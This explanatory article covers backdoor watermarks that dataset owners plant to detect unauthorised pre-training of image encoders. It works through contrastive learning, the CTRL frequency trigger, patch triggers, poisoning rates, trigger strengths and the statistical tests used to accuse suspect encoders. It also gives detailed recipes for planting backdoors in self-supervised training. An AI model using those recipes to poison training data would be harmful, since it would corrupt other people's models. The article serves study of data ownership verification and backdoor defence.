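# Backdoor watermarks for detecting unauthorised pre-training, and why they accuse models trained on other data

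## What is a dataset watermark, and what is it meant to prove about an encoder?

A dataset watermark is a small change that the owner of a dataset makes to some of its items before publishing them, so that the owner can check later whether someone trained a model on the data. A backdoor watermark does this with a trigger, a fixed pattern such as a small square or a faint texture. A model that is trained on enough images with the trigger learns an unusual response to it, and the owner checks for that response by sending the model images that carry the trigger. Researchers first built these watermarks for classifiers and later tried them on encoders, the general-purpose networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested one on encoders and found that it flagged every encoder trained on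 the marked images, but also several that were not.

### What the owner can see

Image collections that anyone can download often come with conditions. Researchers who use ImageNet, a large database of labelled web photographs, must agree to use it "only for non-commercial research and educational purposes", and if they work for a company, the agreement binds the company too. The "owner" of a dataset here means whoever assembled and released it, who may have no rights in any single picture. ImageNet, for example, holds no copyright in the photographs and only compiles lists of web images for each concept, according to its *News and updates* page.

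Suppose a company sells access to an encoder, and the people who released a research-only collection suspect that the company trained on it. The company will not let them inspect the model, but they can pay for an account, send in images and examine the output. The encoder would return a list of numbers for each image, as ordinary commercial services do. According to its documentation, Google Cloud's *Multimodal embeddings API* returns up to 1,408 decimal numbers per image and an identifier for the model, with no caption, label or confidence score. Google Cloud's newer *Gemini Embedding 2* returns 3,072 numbers by default.

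Researchers call this arrangement Encoder-as-a-Service, and Xie and colleagues assume it. They also assume that the dataset's owner does not know the encoder's architecture or training objective. Some auditing schemes require the developer to hand over the training data, the code and intermediate copies of the model, but Xie and colleagues doubt that a company with a commercially valuable model would agree to that, which seems right. Sometimes the owner cannot even see the encoder's outputs, because the company sells only the answers of a classifier built on the encoder.

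### Encoders, embeddings and cosine similarity

The list of numbers is the image's embedding. No single number in it means anything to a person, and an owner learns something only by comparing embeddings with each other. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists $u$ and $v$ and ignores their length:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

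The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The similarity is 1 when the lists point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For $u = (3, 4)$ and $v = (4, 3)$, the products add up to 24 and each list has length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A good encoder gives two photographs of trucks a high similarity, and photographs of a truck and a frog a low one.

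An encoder gets this ability from pre-training, the first and most general stage of its training, usually on a very large collection of unlabelled images. Other people then build on the pre-trained encoder. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) pre-trained an encoder without labels, froze it, and trained only a linear classifier on its embeddings. The classifier chose the right ImageNet category 76.5% of the time, matching a standard network trained with labels throughout. Because pre-training can work this well, encoders are worth selling, and a developer might be tempted to use a well-curated collection whose licence forbids it.

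### Two ways to learn without labels

The method of Chen and colleagues, SimCLR, is a form of contrastive learning. It works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images, 4,096 in their default setting.
2. Make two altered copies of each image by cropping it at random, distorting its colours and blurring it.
3. Run all 8,192 copies through the encoder, and then through a small extra network that the developer throws away after training.
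4. Adjust the encoder so that the two copies of one image come out similar to each other and dissimilar to the copies of every other image.

For a copy $i$ whose partner is copy $j$, the quantity that training reduces is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $z$ is the output of the extra network and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The fraction is close to 1 when copy $i$ is much nearer to its partner than to the other 8,190 copies in the batch, and the loss is then close to 0. Some later methods, such as BYOL and SimSiam, drop the pushing apart and only pull the two copies of each image together. Either way the images themselves supply the training signal and nobody has to say what they show.

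In masked modelling, the developer hides part of each input, such as patches of an image or words in a sentence, and trains the network to predict the missing part from the rest. This objective does not directly pull the embeddings of two copies of one image together. Xie, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Ownership Verification for Pre-trained Masked Models*, report that the embeddings of such networks are harder to tell apart, so a test they had designed for contrastive encoders does not work on masked ones. An owner who does not know how the suspect encoder was trained therefore cannot be sure which kind of test to use.

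### Where backdoor watermarks came from

The idea started with labelled data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking*, borrowed a known attack on classifiers, in which someone slips doctored examples into the training data, and gave it to the dataset owner as a defence. The owner picks a trigger $t$ and a target label, takes 5% of the images, mixes the trigger into each one,

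$$x' = (1-\lambda)\, x + \lambda\, t,$$

and changes the label of each to the target. Here $\lambda$ sets how visible the trigger is at each pixel, and it is zero outside the trigger's area. Li and colleagues used a white square three pixels wide and a black line of the same width. A classifier that trains on this data learns its ordinary task, and also learns that the square or line means the target label.

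To check a suspect classifier, the owner takes 100 images from a class other than the target and compares the probability the classifier assigns to the target label with and without the trigger. If the trigger raises that probability by a wide enough margin (0.5 in the experiments), the owner concludes that the classifier was trained on the marked data. Across two datasets and two architectures, triggered images received the target label between 74% and 99.5% of the time, accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than two percentage points, and the check succeeded in all 100 repetitions.

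Every model that Li and colleagues tested had trained on watermarked data, so the experiment could reveal missed detections but not wrongful accusations, despite its apparently perfect score. Their requirements have the same gap. A watermark should be harmless (models that train on the data still work well), effective (those models carry a detectable imprint) and stealthy (a thief does not notice it). None of these requirements covers how a model trained on other data should respond to the trigger. *Did You Train on My Dataset?* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) gave nearly the same list three years later.

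Wrong labels are easy to find, and even simple data cleaning can remove the marked images, so Tang and colleagues marked only images that already belonged to the target class and left the labels alone. They first altered those images imperceptibly so that the usual visual cues stopped working and the classifier would attend to the trigger. This worked with only 1% of the data marked.

Both recipes need labels during training, to tie the trigger to a particular answer, and again during the check, when the owner reads the probability the classifier assigns to that answer. An unlabelled collection has no labels to set or exploit, and an encoder returns no class probabilities. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, conclude that label-dependent watermarks, which most of the field's methods are, do not work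 for contrastive learning. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, surveyed 27 papers on auditing training data and found that nearly all dealt with classification.

The owner of an unlabelled collection can still check how close an encoder's embeddings are to one another. If the encoder has learned to treat the trigger as an important feature, images that carry it should have embeddings closer together than the same images without it, whatever they show. Xie and colleagues looked for this effect when they turned CTRL, a 2022 method for planting a frequency-based trigger in unlabelled images, into a watermark.

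### Model watermarks and membership inference

The developer of a trained network plants a model watermark to protect it. In *ArmSSL* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), for example, the developer tunes an encoder to give an image and its triggered copy embeddings at roughly right angles, where any other encoder would make them nearly identical. If a rival later sells a stolen copy of the encoder, the developer sends in such pairs and checks for low similarity. This works because the developer controls the training and can add whatever objective is useful. A dataset owner controls only the images and has to hope that someone else's ordinary training will implant the watermark. The developer is the accuser in a dispute over a model watermark but the accused in a dispute over a dataset watermark.

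Membership inference tests whether a given item was in a model's training data, without planting anything in that data beforehand. It works because networks tend to respond slightly differently to items they trained on than to new ones, for instance by making smaller errors on them. Versions that test a whole collection at once are called dataset inference and dataset fingerprinting.

A method that plants nothing in the images also works on a collection that went public years ago, whereas a watermark has to be in the images before the developer downloads them. Xie and colleagues add that altering a dataset can harm the models trained on it and gives a thief something to remove. Li and colleagues' figures suggest the harm is small, but the removal problem is more serious.

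Dai and colleagues object that a fingerprint involves no secret. Anyone can run the same test on the same public images and claim to own them, whereas only the real owner knows how to make the trigger. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) go further in *Position*, arguing that membership inference cannot prove anything about a large commercial model because nobody can establish how that model would have behaved without the disputed data. They accept that watermarked data could provide sound proof, provided the owner chose the mark at random and independently of the model.

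### Four suspects

An owner who queries an encoder does not know how it was trained. Xie and colleagues narrow the possibilities to four cases, and they created each one by splitting a dataset at random and treating one half as the protected data. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| What the developer trained on | Correct finding | Version built from CIFAR-10 | Version built from ImageNette |
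|---|---|---|---|
| The protected dataset only | Exposed | The protected half | The protected half |
| The protected dataset and more | Exposed | Both halves | Both halves |
| Unrelated data | Independent | SVHN, photographs of house numbers | ImageWoof, photographs of dogs |
| Similar data with no overlap | Independent | The other half | The other half |

An encoder is exposed if it pre-trained on the watermarked dataset and independent if it did not. Exposure is harder to detect when the encoder also trained on other data, which dilutes the owner's images. An independent encoder is hard to recognise when it trained on similar data. The two halves of CIFAR-10, for example, contain the same kinds of object, from the same sources, at the same resolution, so whatever an encoder learns about trucks from one half applies to trucks in the other. If one half is protected, an encoder trained on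 the other will still handle the protected images well, and a test that treats this as evidence of exposure will wrongly accuse its developer. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that dataset inference produces many false positives for this reason when encoders trained independently on similar data.

This suspect is probably common in practice, because developers gather images largely by crawling the web, and two developers who crawl the same sites will end up with similar collections. A watermark should be useful in this case. The two halves of CIFAR-10 are alike except for the trigger, which the owner put into only one of them, so a response to the trigger should distinguish the encoder trained on the watermarked half from the independent one. This inference assumes that an encoder trained without the trigger will not respond to it.

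The four cases, which Xie and colleagues say cover nearly every real situation, leave out at least one. Dai and colleagues describe developers who scrape data without knowing that it contains a watermark. An encoder can therefore be exposed even though its developer never knowingly took anything from the owner. A watermark can at best show exposure, not whether the developer broke a licence, although Xie and colleagues call their exposed encoders "illegal".

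### False accusations

A false accusation occurs when a test identifies an independent encoder as trained on the protected dataset. A missed detection occurs when the test clears an exposed encoder. Papers on watermarking tend to lead with detection, but a detection rate means little on its own, because a test that accuses every encoder never misses an exposed one.

A missed detection leaves the owner no worse off than before the test, but a false accusation harms a developer who did nothing wrong. *LiteGuard* (2026), which presents a method for recognising stolen copies of trained models, lists the likely harms as erroneous ownership claims, unnecessary legal or compliance procedures, and damage to reputation and operations. It recommends a stricter threshold for anyone worried about false accusations, although this means missing more real thefts, and treats a positive result as preliminary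 evidence for further inquiry.

The watermark may also have to serve as evidence in court. Zhang and colleagues have in mind disputes such as *Getty Images v. Stability AI* and *New York Times v. OpenAI*, in which one side has to persuade a judge that a model trained on its data. They say the owner must show that the test would very rarely accuse a developer who had not used the data. If independent encoders often respond to the trigger too, the developer can argue that this one did so without training on the data, and the owner cannot use the test to rebut that.

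## How can a planted trigger survive pre-training without labels?

A watermark works only if encoders trained on the marked images learn its trigger, and contrastive training makes this hard. The encoder trains only on altered copies of the published images, and the alterations can remove a small pattern. There are also no labels for the encoder to associate with the trigger. As with labelled data, attackers worked on both problems before watermark designers did, so the research on attacks also explains how the watermarks work.

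### What the alterations do to a small patch

*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced CTRL, gives a typical recipe for making the copies. Training crops each copy to a random 20% to 100% of the image's area and enlarges the crop to full size. It also flips some copies left to right, distorts the colours of 80% and turns 20% grey.

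Cropping is the main threat to a patch. A 25 × 25 crop keeps 61% of a 32 × 32 image and can sit in 64 positions. Only one of those positions includes the whole of a 5 × 5 patch in the bottom right corner, while all 64 include the whole patch if it is in the middle. A 15 × 15 crop keeps 22% of the image, and includes the whole of even a middle patch in just 37% of positions.

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, made an early attempt to plant a trigger in unlabelled images, using a method now known as SSL-Backdoor. They used ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and about 1,300 images in each. They picked one class, such as Rottweilers, and pasted a coloured square 50 pixels wide at a random place on half of its images, which was about 650 images, or 0.5% of the dataset. After pre-training an encoder on this dataset, they trained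 a simple classifier on its embeddings with a small set of clean, labelled images. Then they pasted the square onto the 5,000 validation images and counted how many the classifier mislabelled as Rottweilers.

Across ten choices of marked class, the average number of wrong answers with BYOL rose from 15 for an encoder trained on clean data to 1,442. With MoCo v2, a contrastive method that compares each copy with a stored queue of earlier images, it rose from 23 to 461. Even with BYOL, the patch worked on fewer than a third of the images. The effect also varied widely by class. MoCo v2 produced 1,480 wrong answers when the marked class was tabby cats and 96 when it was pickup trucks.

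The encoder seems to learn the link mainly when both copies show the patch, rather than when one shows the patch and the other shows the dog. When Saha and colleagues arranged for the patch to appear in only one of the two copies, the wrong answers fell from 461 to 52. Their explanation is that the patch looks nearly the same every time, so the encoder can easily use it to match two copies. Because the patch appears only on Rottweilers, the encoder comes to treat it as part of what a Rottweiler looks like. If that is right, the patch has to survive cropping in both copies, which for the corner patch above reduces the chance from 1 in 64 to about 1 in 4,000.

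The explanation also predicts that training methods without matched copies should resist the patch, and they mostly did. The patch had little effect on two older methods, in which the network solves jigsaw puzzles made from images or guesses how far an image has been rotated. With a masked autoencoder, one form of masked modelling, wrong answers rose only from 13 to 82, so an owner would have a much weaker signal to look for in a suspect model trained that way.

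### CTRL: a trigger in every part of the image

Li, Pang and colleagues replaced the patch with a faint ripple of colour across the whole picture. They took the idea from *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021), which had used such ripples against classifiers trained with labels. CTRL makes the trigger in four steps:

1. Convert the image from red, green and blue to a format called YCbCr, which has one channel for brightness (Y) and two for colour (Cb and Cr). People notice small changes in colour less than small changes in brightness, so CTRL leaves Y alone.
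2. Apply a discrete cosine transform to the two colour channels. This rewrites a block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns, from broad and smooth to very fine, with a number for how much of each wave the block contains.
3. Add a fixed amount, the magnitude, to the numbers for a few chosen waves. By default CTRL raises frequencies 15 and 31 by 50.
4. Reverse the transform and convert the image back to red, green and blue.

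The result is easy to calculate. In a block of 32 × 32 pixels, adding magnitude $m$ to the wave with frequency $k$ in both directions changes the colour value at row $n_1$ and column $n_2$ by

$$\Delta(n_1,n_2)=\frac{m}{16}\,\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi(2n_1+1)k}{64}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi(2n_2+1)k}{64}\right)$$

With $m = 50$, each wave changes a colour value by at most about 3 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the trigger is practically invisible.

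The wave with frequency 15 repeats about every 4 pixels and the one with frequency 31 about every 2, so even a crop 15 pixels wide contains more than three repeats of the coarser wave, wherever it falls. Enlarging the crop stretches the ripples and flipping reverses them, but both copies still have a regular colour ripple that clean images lack. Turning a copy grey should remove nearly all of the trigger, because it discards the colour channels. But each copy has only a 20% chance of being turned grey, so both keep their colour 64% of the time, far more often than both would keep a corner patch.

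Wang and colleagues used one middle and one high frequency for their trigger, because people can see strong low-frequency changes and smoothing filters can erase high-frequency ones. CTRL uses the same pair. In training with labels, higher frequencies were also easier to learn. On CIFAR-10, a trigger at frequency 8 succeeded 14% of the time and one at frequency 28 almost always. Li, Pang and colleagues say that lower frequencies work better for encoders but are easier to see.

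A trigger can be faint and spread out and still fail. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) tested invisible triggers that work well on classifiers and found that they failed on encoders, even when the attacker controlled the training. Those triggers resemble the alterations that contrastive training applies to every image. The training teaches the encoder to give an image the same embedding before and after such alterations, so it learns to ignore the trigger too.

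### How matching two copies ties the trigger to a class

Suppose the owner plants the CTRL trigger only in pictures of trucks. Li, Pang and colleagues explain what follows with a simplified model. Let $x$ be a clean picture of a truck, $r$ the trigger, $x_*$ the picture with the trigger in it and $f$ the encoder. The model assumes that the embedding of the triggered picture is a blend:

$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r)$$

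The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share of the blended embedding, and a stronger trigger gives a larger $\alpha$. This blending holds approximately for encoders that map a mixture of two inputs to a mixture of their embeddings.

Contrastive training raises the similarity between the triggered picture and its other altered copy, written $x_*^+$. Putting the blend in for both copies gives

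$$f(x_*)\cdot f(x_*^+) = (1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+) \;+\; \alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+) \;+\; \alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)\cdot f(r^+) + f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\big]$$

- **Truck with truck**, $(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+)$: raising this makes the encoder recognise the same truck in both copies, which is ordinary contrastive learning.
- **Trigger with trigger**, $\alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+)$: raising this makes the encoder recognise the trigger after cropping and recolouring. It can only do so if the trigger survives the alterations.
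- **Truck with trigger**, the part in square brackets: raising this moves the embedding of the trigger towards the embedding of trucks. Nobody asked for this, but it comes with matching the copies.

When $\alpha$ is 0.1, the truck-with-truck part has a weight of 0.81 and the truck-with-trigger part has 0.18, so the encoder gains little by linking the truck to the trigger. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, the truck-with-trigger part has half of the total weight. When $\alpha$ is 0.9, its weight falls back to 0.18, and most of the weight is on matching the trigger with itself.

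Li, Pang and colleagues turned this into a theorem. It assumes that a well-trained encoder gives two copies of one image a similarity of at least $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is small, and that alterations leave the trigger's embedding unchanged. It also assumes that embeddings of unrelated images are on average at right angles. Let $\tilde{x}_*$ be a picture of something else, say a frog, with the trigger added. Its average similarity to a clean truck is then at least

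$$\alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.02$, this comes to 0.09 when $\alpha$ is 0.1, 0.80 when $\alpha$ is 0.9, and slightly below zero when $\alpha$ is 0.99. The theorem therefore guarantees little when the trigger is very faint and nothing when it is extremely strong.

The proof assumes much of its conclusion. It treats the blend of the truck part and the trigger part as if it had length 1, but two vectors of length 1 have a blend of length 1 only if they are identical. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a real encoder could give two copies of a triggered truck a similarity of 1 while keeping the two parts at right angles, which the proof rules out by assumption. A falling lower bound also doesn't prove that the effect itself falls.

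The measurements are more convincing. Li, Pang and colleagues took 1,000 triggered images from all classes, found the 100 nearest neighbours of each among altered copies of clean images, and measured the share of neighbours that came from the marked class. As they made the trigger stronger, this share rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. The attack's success rate rose and fell in the same way, with a delay. When training used labels, the success rate rose to about 100% and stayed there.

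The two kinds of training also arrange the embeddings differently. When the same researchers planted the trigger in labelled data, the classifier gave the triggered images the target label 100% of the time but embedded them in a separate cluster from the target class. An encoder trained with SimCLR embedded the triggered images among the trucks.

At high strength, triggered images become less close to trucks. In the model, they still keep getting closer to one another as $\alpha$ grows, and a dataset owner checks for this closeness to one another. The blending formula does not require the encoder to have trained on the trigger, so an independent encoder might also show some of it.

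### How well it worked in 2022

These papers measure success by the share of test images carrying the trigger that a classifier assigns to the marked class. Li, Pang and colleagues planted images that made up 1% of the pre-training data. After pre-training, they trained a small classifier on the encoder's embeddings with 50 labelled images per class, then tested it with the trigger added to every test image. Guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) or ImageNet-100.

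| Training data | Trigger | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CTRL | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch, random position | 33.2% | 46.2% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch, fixed in the corner | 10.5% | 11.2% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | None planted, clean encoder | 9.9% | 12.2% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CTRL | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Patch, random position | 4.2% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
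| ImageNet-100 | CTRL | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | Patch, random position | 10.2% | 7.6% | 5.5% |

CTRL beat the patch in every case, and the patch fixed in the corner did no better than guessing, which is consistent with the cropping arithmetic. CTRL was much weaker on ImageNet-100, even though the researchers had shrunk those images to 64 × 64 pixels. Success also varied with the network's design. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, it ranged from 85.3% for the default network, ResNet-18, to 38.3% for the lighter ShuffleNet-V2.

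The clean encoders scored at the level of guessing, but this does not rule out false accusations. The measure only registers a triggered image if its embedding shifts far enough to change the classifier's answer, so a smaller shift would not show up.

A trigger can still work when the classifier uses different classes from those in pre-training. Li, Pang and colleagues also pre-trained an encoder on marked CIFAR-100 images and built a CIFAR-10 classifier on it. Its accuracy was 55.7% on clean images and 20.5% on triggered ones. When the new task lacked the marked class, the classifier tended to assign triggered images to similar classes, such as buses when the owner had marked trucks.

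### How many images to mark, and how strongly

Marking more images makes the trigger much more effective. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, raising the share of marked images from 0.1% to 1% increased CTRL's success rate by 61 percentage points, and at 0.5% the rate was a little under 50%. The patch also needs a minimum share of marked images. When Saha and colleagues marked 1% of ImageNet-100, the encoder trained with MoCo v2 made 1,683 errors, but at 0.05% it behaved almost like a clean one.

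The trigger can be stronger in testing than in planting, because the planted images have to get past anyone who inspects the dataset, while only the owner and the suspect's server see the test images. CTRL therefore uses magnitude 50 for planting and 100 for testing. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with SimCLR, raising only the test magnitude from 50 to 250 lifted success from 36% to 99%. A separate table in the same paper gives 67% at a test magnitude of 50, so the exact figures are not very stable. Later users have changed the settings. For example, *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) marked only 0.5% of the images and set the magnitude to 100 on CIFAR-10.

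An owner can use a stronger trigger at test time without making the watermark less secret, and the stronger trigger makes an exposed encoder easier to detect. It also changes the test images more for every other encoder, so the owner needs to know how independent encoders respond at the same strength.

A developer may later retrain the whole encoder for a particular task instead of only adding a classifier. At magnitude 100, this retraining reduced CTRL's success from 86.3% to 71.7%, so the trigger largely survived.

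### The owner needs images of one class

CTRL plants its trigger only in images of a single class, although training uses no labels. In the blending model, the trigger becomes linked to whatever images it appears on, so a trigger that appears on images of every class does not move towards any particular one. Saha and colleagues tested this kind of placement by putting their patch on a random 5% of all images, ten times the usual number. The classifier's accuracy on patched images was only about 5 points lower than with a clean encoder, and they concluded that the encoder had not associated the patch strongly with any class.

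The owner therefore needs some images that they know to be of the same kind. The papers describe this as a small set, which is true for CIFAR-10, where 1% of the data is 500 of the 5,000 images in a class. In ImageNet-100, 1% is an entire class. In the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, marking every image in one class reaches only 0.1%. Saha and colleagues did this with Rottweilers, and the number of wrong answers still rose from a clean level of 52 to 1,013. They suggest that a few hundred marked images might be enough in a very large collection, but they did not test this on anything larger than ImageNet. Someone who has scraped ten million unsorted photographs would need 100,000 of one kind to reach 1%.

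### Blurring, and triggers designed to survive it

The CTRL experiments left out blurring, one of the alterations SimCLR's designers used. Blurring averages each pixel with its neighbours, which mostly removes a ripple that repeats every few pixels. By the standard formula, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel leaves roughly a tenth of the wave with frequency 15 and almost none of the wave with frequency 31.

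Blurring had just as severe an effect in training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, added it to SimSiam on ImageNet-100, and CTRL's success fell from 35.6% to 1.0%. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, marked 0.5% of CIFAR-10 and got success rates of 11% to 22% with blurring and 40% to 81% without it. A developer who uses a standard recipe with blurring may therefore remove most of a CTRL watermark without knowing it was there. Random noise is less of a problem. Li, Pang and colleagues added noise of up to 16 steps out of 255 to the training images and CTRL still worked, although at 25 steps its success dropped to 16%.

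Even without blurring, different groups get very different results from the same method. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and 1% of images marked, Li, Pang and colleagues report 85%, Sun and colleagues report 32%, and Dai and colleagues report 98% in their 2026 study of such attacks as watermarks. An owner who doesn't know a suspect's training settings cannot rely on any one of these figures.

Sun and colleagues think that blurring is only part of the problem. Two trucks with the same trigger are still different images, so contrastive training pushes them apart, which works against the link between trigger and class. A fixed trigger can't avoid this, so they trained a small network, BLTO, to generate a trigger for each image while simulating the contrastive training that the trigger would have to survive. On ImageNet-100, BLTO succeeded at least 96% of the time with each of three training methods,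 and blurring made no difference.

Chen, Gui and colleagues used cropping instead of resisting it. They put any picture containing the trigger next to a clean picture of the marked class on one wide canvas, so that two random crops often catch the trigger in one and the class in the other. The method reached between 65% and 97% on ImageNet-100 with 0.5% of images marked, but the dataset then contains hundreds of collages that anyone looking through it can find.

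They also tested BLTO's triggers on CIFAR-10 with encoders that had never trained on marked images. Between 80% and 90% of the triggered images still ended up in the target class, because the generated triggers had come to resemble that class. This hardly matters to an attacker, who only needs the image to end up in the wrong class, but a dataset owner who relied on the same trigger would accuse nearly every model, whether or not it had trained on the marked images.

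## How is a suspect encoder tested, and how is the test scored?

Researchers developed, for classifiers, the statistics that compare a suspect model's responses to clean and triggered images. The encoder test uses much of the same procedure, but without requiring a minimum difference between the two sets of responses or including a control with a different trigger.

### The test for classifiers

*Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure that many later papers follow. As in the 2020 check, the owner compares the probability of the target label, say "truck", with and without the trigger on 100 images from other classes. The owner then uses a paired t-test to check whether the average difference, called the gap, is larger than a margin $\tau$, which was 0.2 in the paper's experiments.

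A t-test measures how large an average is relative to the scatter of the measurements behind it. The paired version compares each triggered image only with its own clean copy, so it doesn't matter that some pictures look more like trucks than others.

The test begins with a null hypothesis, the unremarkable explanation that the owner has to refute. Here it is that the trigger raises the probability of "truck" by no more than $\tau$. The owner then calculates

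$$t = \frac{\bar{d} - \tau}{s/\sqrt{m}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the gap, $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual differences and $m$ is the number of images. The p-value is the probability of getting a $t$ at least this large if the true gap were exactly $\tau$. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a result this extreme would come up less than once in 20 tries.

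Here is an invented example with five images. Each entry gives the probability of "truck" without the trigger and then with it.

| Test image | Exposed classifier | Independent classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Frog | 0.02 → 0.52 | 0.02 → 0.04 |
| Ship | 0.01 → 0.31 | 0.01 → 0.04 |
| Dog | 0.05 → 0.75 | 0.05 → 0.06 |
| Horse | 0.03 → 0.43 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Bird | 0.04 → 0.64 | 0.04 → 0.04 |
| Gap | 0.50 | 0.02 |

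With $\tau = 0.2$, the exposed classifier has a $t$ of 4.2 and a p-value of about 0.007, so the owner concludes that the classifier was trained on the marked data. The independent classifier has a p-value of almost 1. But if the owner had set $\tau$ to zero, the independent classifier's p-value would be 0.024, and the owner would accuse its developer because of a rise of two percentage points.

A p-value of 0.007 accounts only for chance in the owner's choice of test images, so it does not mean that the developer has a 0.7% chance of being innocent. The test can show that the gap is larger than $\tau$. To conclude that the encoder was trained on the owner's data, the owner has to assume that only exposed models have gaps that large.

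The p-value also depends heavily on how many images the owner sends. In one of the CIFAR-10 experiments by Li, Zhu and colleagues, it was $10^{-46}$ with 20 images and $10^{-149}$ with 140, for the same kind of watermark. With enough images, even a true gap only slightly above the margin $\tau$ will give a p-value below 0.05. The choice of $\tau$ therefore matters more than the size of the p-value.

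The trigger does not have to work every time. Li, Zhu and colleagues show that the test succeeds if

$$\sqrt{m-1}\,(W-\beta-\tau) - t_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{W-W^2} > 0$$

where $W$ is the share of triggered images that get the target label, $\beta$ is an upper limit on the target label's probability for clean images, and $t_{1-\alpha}$ is a constant set by the cutoff and the number of images (about 1.66 for a cutoff of 0.05 and 100 images). If $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\tau$ is 0.2, the trigger needs to work on about 39% of 100 images, or on half of 20.

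Some suspects return only a label, without probabilities. For these, Li, Zhu and colleagues use a rank-based Wilcoxon test to compare the returned label numbers with the number of the target label. This version is weaker. On ImageNet its p-values for exposed classifiers were as high as 0.018, while the version with probabilities never gave one above $10^{-23}$. The Wilcoxon result also depends on how the owner happened to number the classes, and the researchers advise choosing a target near the middle of the list.

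### Three control scenarios

A small p-value on an exposed model shows that the test can detect exposure. To check whether anything else also produces a small p-value, Li, Zhu and colleagues ran the test in three scenarios, which later papers on classifier watermarks have largely copied.

| Scenario | Correct result | What the correct result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Real trigger, exposed model | Small p-value | The watermark is too weak to detect |
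| Different trigger, exposed model | Large p-value | The model reacts this way to any odd pattern |
| Real trigger, independent model | Large p-value | The trigger has this effect on models that never learned it |

The different-trigger scenario also protects against impostors. If a marked model reacted to any pattern, a stranger could make one up, run the test and claim to own the data. The test would correctly show that the model trained on marked data, but the stranger would not be the owner of that data.

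For image classifiers, the real trigger produced gaps of 0.72 to 0.99 on exposed models. In the other two scenarios, the gaps were around 0.001 or smaller, and every p-value was 1. The results were just as clear for text. Almost any margin would have worked with gaps this far apart, so these experiments are little help in choosing one.

### When the margin decides the verdict

The choice of margin matters much more for the untargeted watermark, which Li, Bai and colleagues designed to be safer (*Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, 2022). With an ordinary backdoor watermark, anyone who discovers the trigger can force a model to give the target answer. An untargeted watermark instead teaches the model to get triggered images wrong in unpredictable ways, so nobody can steer it towards a particular mistake.

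The owner therefore looks at the probability of each image's correct label and tests whether the trigger lowers it by more than $\tau$. Li, Bai and colleagues used only images that the suspect classified correctly without the trigger, and set $\tau$ to 0.25. They then repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with smaller margins. These are the p-values for the version of the watermark that leaves the training labels correct:

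| Margin $\tau$ | Real trigger, exposed | Different trigger, exposed | Real trigger, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{-27}$ | $10^{-8}$ | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | $10^{-24}$ | $10^{-5}$ | 0.98 |
| 0.10 | $10^{-22}$ | 0.005 | 1.0 |
| 0.15 | $10^{-19}$ | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| 0.20 | $10^{-16}$ | 0.65 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | $10^{-14}$ | 0.97 | 1.0 |

The test fails the different-trigger control when the margin is below 0.15. The wrong trigger lowered the probability of the correct label by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.61 for the real one. Li, Bai and colleagues blame the untargeted design, which makes sense, because many unfamiliar patterns could make a classifier less sure of the right answer, but few would push it towards one particular wrong answer. They added the margin for this reason and advise owners to choose it to suit their needs, since a larger margin causes fewer misjudgements but misses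 more real thefts.

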